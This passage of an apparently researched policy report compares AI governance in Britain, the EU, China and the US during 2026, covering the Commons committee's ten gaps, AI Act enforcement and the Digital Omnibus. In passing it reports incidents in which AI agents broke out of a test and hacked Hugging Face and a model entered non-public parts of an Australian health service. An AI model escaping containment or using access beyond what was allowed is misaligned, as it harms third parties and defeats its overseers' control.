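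Burnham was not copying Washington, since the British proposal asks for a form of the global control of AI that Trump rejects. Both governments became more worried about AI during 2026 because of the same incidents, but Britain chose a more international response. The plan still depends on Washington. The G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Trump could block the compact or strip it of substance.

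Separately from the government, King Charles hosted a summit on 4 December that produced the Dumfries House Principles. He has moral authority and can bring people together, but the principles create no legal duty. Only Parliament, or ministers using powers it has given them, can create one.

### The ten gaps

The fullest British case for a law came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, and seven of its eleven members are Labour. Its inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that led them to leave. The committee then heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by the institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into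 AI security risks* (2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out five weeks later, on 18 November. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, and argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The committee therefore saw growth as a reason to pass an AI law, though ministers had cited it as a reason to delay one.

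It found ten gaps in Britain's protection:

1. There are no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on thresholds, but companies still set their own.
2. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models. The narrow bill of 2024 would have dealt with this one.
3. Safety claims lack independent verification. The October measures offered support to firms that do such checks, but no developer has to use them.
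4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are too weak. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test, so a rule that began at release would have missed them.
5. Developers do not have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Narayan has asked them to hold back systems that they cannot control, and they are free to ignore him.
6. Nobody has to report AI incidents. The cyber bill would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours, but a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own laboratory would probably fall outside that duty.
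7. Ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Washington improvised such a power in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic.
8. Safeguards for irreversible release are insufficient. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and the committee worries especially about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control.
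9. Liability and redress are inadequate. The human rights committee had likewise found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection. Much of what outsiders know about safety inside these companies comes from people who have left them.

The committee admires the AI Security Institute but objects that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee early access or disclosure of incidents, and it leaves open what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants elected ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

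It also acknowledges that a law would not be enough and proposes combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It accepts that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### Would a law cost Britain the best models?

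Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg on 6 December that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty. He argued that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He added that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players but no rules (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said it is "not as easy" as to "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) stresses his point that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

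The Guardian reported the same day that officials also fear privately that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. This is plausible, because a company has less reason to open an unfinished model to a body whose findings might lead to a fine or a ban. The institute can do its job because it tests models and has no power to punish, so a badly designed law could give Britain more authority over AI companies but leave it knowing less about their models.

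Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Governments routinely do this with other imports. A car made abroad, for example, must meet British safety rules before anyone sells it in Britain. Britain also has a developer to regulate at home, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

Byrne's argument is strongest for harms from models sold to British users. It is much weaker for models that an American company uses only internally, and for Chinese weights that anyone can download. Those are the fourth and eighth gaps, and Reynolds is right that British law could do little about them without foreign help.

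But his argument is stronger against some of the ten than others. It is strongest against a compulsory test before release, which could delay a launch and expose trade secrets. It is weak against protection for whistleblowers or clearer liability, which need no early access to any model. It is also weak against incident reporting, because a company that already has to report critical incidents to California would have little reason to leave the British market over a similar duty.

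Reynolds gave no example of a developer withdrawing from a country because of a testing law. The nearest comparison is the European Union, where duties on the same companies began to apply in August 2025. The clearest case of lost access came from US export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and Britain had passed no law that could have provoked them. The danger Reynolds describes is therefore real, but not regulating does not protect Britain from it.

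His position is also hard to reconcile with those of his colleagues. Narayan, who holds a joint post in Reynolds's department, had promised in October to legislate where necessary. Burnham's third guardrail would let independent experts check what developers do. In the week before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become normal practice. All of them could agree on a test that every country imposed at once, which is roughly what Burnham wants from the G20. British policy therefore depends on an international agreement that Trump has said he does not want.

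## Did the European Union follow?

The European Union followed only in part, and not on frontier AI. After January 2025 it dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI and postponed its rules on sensitive uses, such as hiring, by more than a year. But it kept the legal duties it places on developers of the most capable models, began enforcing them on the date it set in 2024, and has since sent questions to more than 30 companies.

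The EU has delayed some of the AI Act's rules but not others. Headlines about a delay to "the AI Act" usually refer to rules that have little to do with frontier risk.

### Uses and models

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. A system is *high-risk* if it does a sensitive task, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit or helping the police, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. Its supplier must manage its risks, train it on suitable data and make sure that people can oversee it. These duties apply whether a program that ranks CVs is simple or runs on the latest model.

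A separate chapter places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, however customers use the models. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, but only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on model developers.

### What frontier developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the potential to cause large-scale harm across the EU, have more to do:

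1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. A warning from the Commission's panel of scientists can also lead it to designate a smaller model.
3. Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the developer must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

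The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous before the duties begin. A developer that wants an exemption has to make the case for it.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks in question, which include cyberattacks, loss of control, disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, harmful manipulation, and threats to basic rights. Trump's June order is far narrower because it singles out models only for their cyber ability.

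Models already on the market when the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The original 2024 text set both dates.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the four systemic-risk duties in a few lines. Independent experts invited by the Commission turned them into procedures in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, over two months after the Act's deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for developers whose models pose systemic risk.

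Before it releases such a model, a signatory must:

- write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and explains what it will do at each level;
- examine four risks in every case (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and look for others;
- test the model and normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available;
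- decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold the model back or restrict it if they are not;
- secure the model's weights against theft;
- send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and update the report, at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm: two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm.

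Much of the code repeats what companies promised in Seoul, and they still choose their own thresholds. But under the Seoul commitments, nobody could overrule a company that judged its own model safe. Under the code, the AI Office receives the company's reasoning, and the Act lets it dispute that reasoning and impose a fine.

Companies may decline to sign the code, but they must then show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties.

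By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Cohere had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

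Elon Musk had just spent months inside the Trump administration, yet his company xAI accepted the European code's chapter on severe risks and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta stayed out of the code and later signed Trump's White House accord, which no law enforces. Meta gained little by staying out, because the Act binds it anyway.

### The powers that began in August 2026

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, whereas California's law on frontier developers caps penalties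 at $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission's testers ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to change the system's state while they use it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they do, so that the company cannot learn the tests and prepare for them. Before hiring outside experts, the Commission must check their ties to the developer, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Before any fine, the company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

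The regulation's most powerful provision lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission issued the regulation under two articles of the Act, one on evaluations and one on procedure for fines, and a company might argue in court that neither lets it ban a model in advance. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

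Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, which has the experts but none of these rights, the EU has the rights but too few experts. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

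### How the AI Office has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have finished their preparations. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

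The EU sent information requests about safety, security and training methods to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. Such broad requests seem more like a first survey of the industry than a set of investigations.

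The Commission soon became blunter. On 11 September, a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," he replied, according to an AFP report cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models.

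In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, reports that some of these requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks their models had carried out, after the office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

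Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, probably in part because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agents were still in a test. But the exclusion does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, and an attack on another company's live systems closely resembles one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's duty to manage systemic risk also lasts from the model's main training run through the rest of its life. Even so, the Act might not cover a model that its developer never releases. British MPs found the same gap in the UK's protections, and the EU was supposed to have closed it.

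This question affects both what the AI Office finds out and what it can punish. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively. If the duty to report incidents clearly covered models under test, the office would have had a right to hear from OpenAI directly.

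The office has since opened channels that could bring in such news from other sources, including a secure tool for whistleblowers and a complaints route for companies that build on other firms' models. It also has a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and British governments, admires the EU's approach to testing. He told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*) that European researchers start from specific threats, such as a biological attack, and measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. He said they also want several independent checks rather than the developer's assessment alone. Canal sells evaluations, so he is not a neutral judge.

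Known enforcement had not gone beyond questions and warnings by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism in the autumn over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI rules. Four months is a short time for a case that requires evidence, preliminary findings and a hearing, so the lack of a fine proves little yet. It will matter much more whether the office acts on answers it finds unsatisfactory.

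### The liability directive

The EU retreated most clearly by withdrawing the AI liability directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people sue for compensation when AI harmed them. Victims often cannot show what went wrong inside an opaque system, so the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company disproved it.

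The Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance spoke in Paris, and formally withdrew it later that year. The speech cannot have caused the decision, because officials draft a work programme over weeks. The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement. This was credible, since the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and a month earlier a draft opinion for the Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary. But the wish to look friendlier to business, which Washington was encouraging, may still have been decisive.

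European victims still have a remedy in a revised directive on defective products, which now covers software, including AI. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, without proof of fault. It does not cover harms such as discrimination, for which the withdrawn directive would have made claims easier.

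The withdrawal did not weaken any duty on frontier developers, since the directive was never law. But it removed a source of pressure on them. For example, the directive would have made it easier for a business hacked by a rogue AI agent to prove its case.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published its plan to simplify the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a package on digital law. The final version is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply six days later.

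| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
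| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also cuts some rules permanently. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the Act had required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Fewer components count as safety components, so fewer products are classed as containing high-risk AI. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, which is instead covered by the EU's separate law on machines. The Commission must amend that law to include equivalent requirements.

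The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, and the evidence supports this. Gao notes that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Companies would have struggled to comply without finished standards, and many countries would have had no regulator to check whether they did. But the EU and its members were responsible for being late, and they could have spent the money to catch up instead of postponing the rules.

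### Did any frontier duty get weaker?

The Omnibus makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. None amends Articles 51 to 55, which define models with systemic risk and set their developers' duties; Articles 88 to 94, which contain most of the Commission's powers over models; or Article 101, which sets the fines. The compute threshold and the Commission's power to revise it are also unchanged.

The Omnibus does make one change to the frontier rules. Article 56 used to let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removes that option on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish its assessment, and a developer that follows an adequate code can still rely on it to show compliance. The loss is therefore small, but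 the Commission can no longer use approval to give the code more force against a company like Meta that refuses to sign, and must instead enforce the shorter and vaguer duties in the Act.

In other ways the Omnibus strengthens the AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When it supervises those systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. Lawmakers also required that the office have adequate resources, but they set no figure and made the funding subject to the normal budget process.

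A softening of the code drew more protest. In spring 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object that the third draft made assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code partly met their objection. Signatories must consider such risks when they look for systemic ones, but they must assess only the four named risks in every case. The code therefore gives weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control priority over rights. Britain made much the same choice when it renamed its institute.

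### Two readings

Some critics argue that the EU has quietly retreated. It abandoned its liability law and delayed its high-risk rules just before they would have applied. It assigned a few dozen people to check the world's most advanced models, and it learned of the summer's worst incident from a blog. These critics say the EU has kept the frontier duties in law because they cause it no trouble until it enforces them, and that it will not enforce them strictly against American companies.

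The texts suggest that the EU did not follow the US retreat on frontier AI. Lawmakers had the AI Act open for amendment from November 2025 to July 2026, during the strongest US campaign against foreign regulation of its technology companies, but they did not change the Act's duties for frontier models. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause. The Commission broke that promise for high-risk systems within five months but kept it for general-purpose models.

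That reversal is also weak evidence that the EU followed Washington. If American policy had caused it, the Commission would more likely have wavered soon after January 2025 than refused a pause in July and proposed one in November. The drive to simplify EU regulation began in 2024, with Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and then the Budapest declaration. The EU had its own reasons to want lighter rules for ordinary businesses, and office suppliers and machine makers had far more to gain from the Omnibus than OpenAI did.

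The EU's official language moved in the opposite direction from Washington's during 2026. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for developers to pace the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Her pledge met doubt within a day, for example in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The AI Act lets the Commission restrict individual models in the EU but gives it no general power to slow development, and most frontier developers train their models elsewhere.

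Virkkunen has also promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. The EU backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk's October newsletter.

The critics have a stronger argument about capacity. If an office lacks the staff to check whether companies are meeting their duties, companies can file long reports that nobody has time to challenge. It is too early to tell whether this has happened. If it has, it would be a failure of enforcement, whereas the United States cancelled the duty to report in January 2025.

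### Do the EU and American states agree?

The EU looks less isolated if the comparison is with American states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It finds the same four elements throughout:

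- a written safety framework, regularly updated;
- publication of that framework, often with parts removed;
- an assessment of each model's dangerous capabilities;
- measures to reduce the risks.

Nearly all of them also require companies to secure their models, and many require incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU code vary the deadline with its severity.

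If CSIS is right, the common objection that European rules drive developers away is weaker, because a company that already writes a framework for California can adapt it for Brussels at modest cost. The German Marshall Fund suggests that the AI Office should deal directly with the California and New York bodies that enforce these laws, which could allow cooperation even when the White House is hostile.

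The agreement covers less than it appears to, however. CSIS notes that the stricter American bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror existing company practice. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills requires this. Governments have therefore mostly agreed to require procedures that companies helped design. Those procedures go back at least to the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so the similarity does not show that American states copied Europe or that Europe copied them.

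The EU's rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm. Their compute threshold is lower than in most American bills, and the EU can designate smaller models as covered. The American bills define catastrophe numerically, typically as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The European definition sets no such minimum and includes damage to infrastructure, the environment and people's rights.

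The EU code and California's law differ even on publication. California makes large developers publish their frameworks. The EU code requires a published summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and otherwise developers submit the full document to the AI Office in confidence. The EU's approach may therefore give regulators more information about a developer than California's does, but give the public less.

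The sharpest disagreement is over outside testing. California and New York dropped a requirement for independent evaluation before their laws passed, and ask companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The AI Act does not require independent evaluation either, and the EU relies on the code, which allows exceptions. Illinois has approved a bill that would require it.

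## What has China proposed to the world on AI safety?

Since January 2025 China has moved in the opposite direction from the United States on international AI agreements. It published a global action plan in July 2025 and founded an international organisation with 28 other countries a year later. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a dialogue and an alert channel. But most of its proposals are about access to AI and help for poorer countries. None imposes a legal duty on developers, and China discusses the dangers of the most capable models mainly in its talks with the United States.

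### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative is a short statement of principles that calls for testing AI according to its risk and for developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also calls on governments to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing the technology.

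The rest of the Initiative is about relations between states. It says that every country, whatever its size, should have an equal right to develop AI, and that developing countries should have a bigger say in governing it. It supports talks at the United Nations on an international body for AI, and opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold other countries back. This was plainly a complaint about the United States, which had tightened controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before.

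Xi therefore took up China's two main themes, human control and objections to American restrictions, during Joe Biden's presidency, not in response to Trump. Two weeks after the announcement, China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

### The thirteen points

China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025 at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan is a conference document, not a treaty, and its 13 points fall roughly into four groups.

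| Subject | Points | What the plan calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Development and adoption | 1, 2, 3, 9 | More AI in industry, farming, health care and schools; public services that adopt it first; fewer "technology barriers" between countries |
| Access and resources | 4, 5, 6, 7, 12 | Data centres and clean power, open-source software, shared data, efficient chips, training and joint laboratories, with help for the Global South |
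| Standards and institutions | 8, 11, 13 | Work through international standards bodies; the UN as the main channel; forums for companies and researchers |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing and emergency response |

The tenth point asks countries to:

- assess AI risks in good time and build a widely recognised framework for governing them;
- explore managing AI by category and by tier;
- build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks;
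- share information about threats and develop emergency responses;
- improve standards for data security and personal information;
- spend more on research, and make AI easier to interpret;
- explore ways of tracing AI services, to prevent misuse;
- set up open platforms for sharing good practice.

Safety also comes up briefly in other points. The ninth calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and the fifth mentions technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The twelfth proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. This could save poorer countries the cost of testing models themselves, and it would also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad using tests done in China.

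The plan names no frontier risks, such as biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that evades its operators, and it doesn't separate the most capable models from other AI. "Controllability" appears twice in the introduction without a definition. The plan uses "thresholds" only to mean barriers to using AI, which it proposes to lower. The Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the Seoul ministerial statement, which China did not sign, was far more specific than either.

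The plan also contains no enforceable duties. Its usual verbs are "need to", "encourage" and "explore", and it sets no penalties, deadlines or compute thresholds. The word "enforce" appears once, in a passage on data and privacy protection in the public sector.

Some of the vagueness comes from language. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so "AI safety" in an official translation can cover data leaks and criminal misuse as well as a model that behaves dangerously by itself. Much of the tenth point is about data security. The intended audience probably explains more of the vagueness. Most countries have no frontier developer, so China has little reason to dwell on rules for such companies in a text meant to win those countries' support.

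Even so, one idea in the tenth point, sharing information about threats and preparing emergency responses, is roughly what China and the United States agreed to do 14 months later.

### An organisation in Shanghai

At the same 2025 conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China.

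The other founders are twelve Asian countries, ten African countries, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which makes 29 with China. On that count, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and every EU member stayed out. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Neither report names Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India among the members.

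The membership therefore barely overlaps with the group that built the safety institutes, and none of the ten countries whose leaders backed such institutes at Seoul is a named founder. Brazil is an exception to the usual division, since it signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, and then joined the Chinese organisation.

Under the founding agreement, WAICO is to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair and serves all humanity. Those aims are broad enough to include frontier risk, but Xinhua's report mentions no power to test a model, inspect a developer or penalise a member. It presents WAICO mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and give more countries a say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could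 not govern the technology. His support matters to Beijing, which has to persuade other governments that a Shanghai-based body complements the UN rather than competes with it.

Xi opened the conference the next day and asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. He wanted countries to be more aware of risk and to keep AI "secure and controllable". He also said they should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others', according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). He did not name the United States, but Washington usually justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

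His specific promises were all about development:

- 5,000 places for developing countries on AI training courses and seminars over five years;
- centres for applying AI, set up with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. But Xi attached no number, date or institution to keeping AI controllable.

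### The channel with Washington

The US and China had talked about AI before Trump returned to office. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese negotiators the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, constructive and part of consultations on trade.

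Bessent said that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. They aimed to reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents getting out of control, and to set up an emergency hotline, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). This put loss of control on the agenda between the US and China two months after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

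The leaders met on 24 September and agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a further exchange in the autumn and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side, and they are almost identical apart from two differences. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called it an "AI Dialogue", although the White House said that both sides had agreed on Trump's term. The US also promised the next exchange "by November", while China promised it "in November".

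A quick message through the channel could prevent retaliation if a model attacks a foreign network without anyone's instructions and the victim mistakes this for a deliberate act by the other government. But nobody has explained publicly which incidents would warrant an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed this out the day after the visit. This was still true in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who warned that without shared criteria, either side could still misread a technical accident as an attack.

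A channel between two countries also leaves out other countries. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The September agreement would not require Washington or Beijing to warn Australia about such a case.

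China's side seems to have thought about these gaps. In the autumn Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators on what the November talks might cover. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects:

1. Both sides would work out what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
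2. They would settle which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report.
3. They would place the talks in a wider framework, so that other countries also have a voice.

This is much more concrete than anything in the 2025 Action Plan, and the second subject comes close to proposing a binding rule between the two states. But it is only a commentary, and in its official summary China promised only an exchange on risks and benefits. According to the same article, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that California could build trust with China first, since the federal government may move slowly.

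### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the promised round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would itself advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as due in November and reported no result. The American wording, "by November", would allow Washington to count the leaders' meeting as the promised round. The Chinese wording would allow this too, but Chinese readers had reason to expect a meeting of officials.

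Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In public, Xi said he wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported.

Their private talks seem to have gone better. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He gave no details, but Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

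If he is right, the Shenzhen agreement extended the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military action. But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", and later said that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets mid-battle would violate the first version but might well comply with the second. Neither version covers a civilian model that escapes its developer's control.

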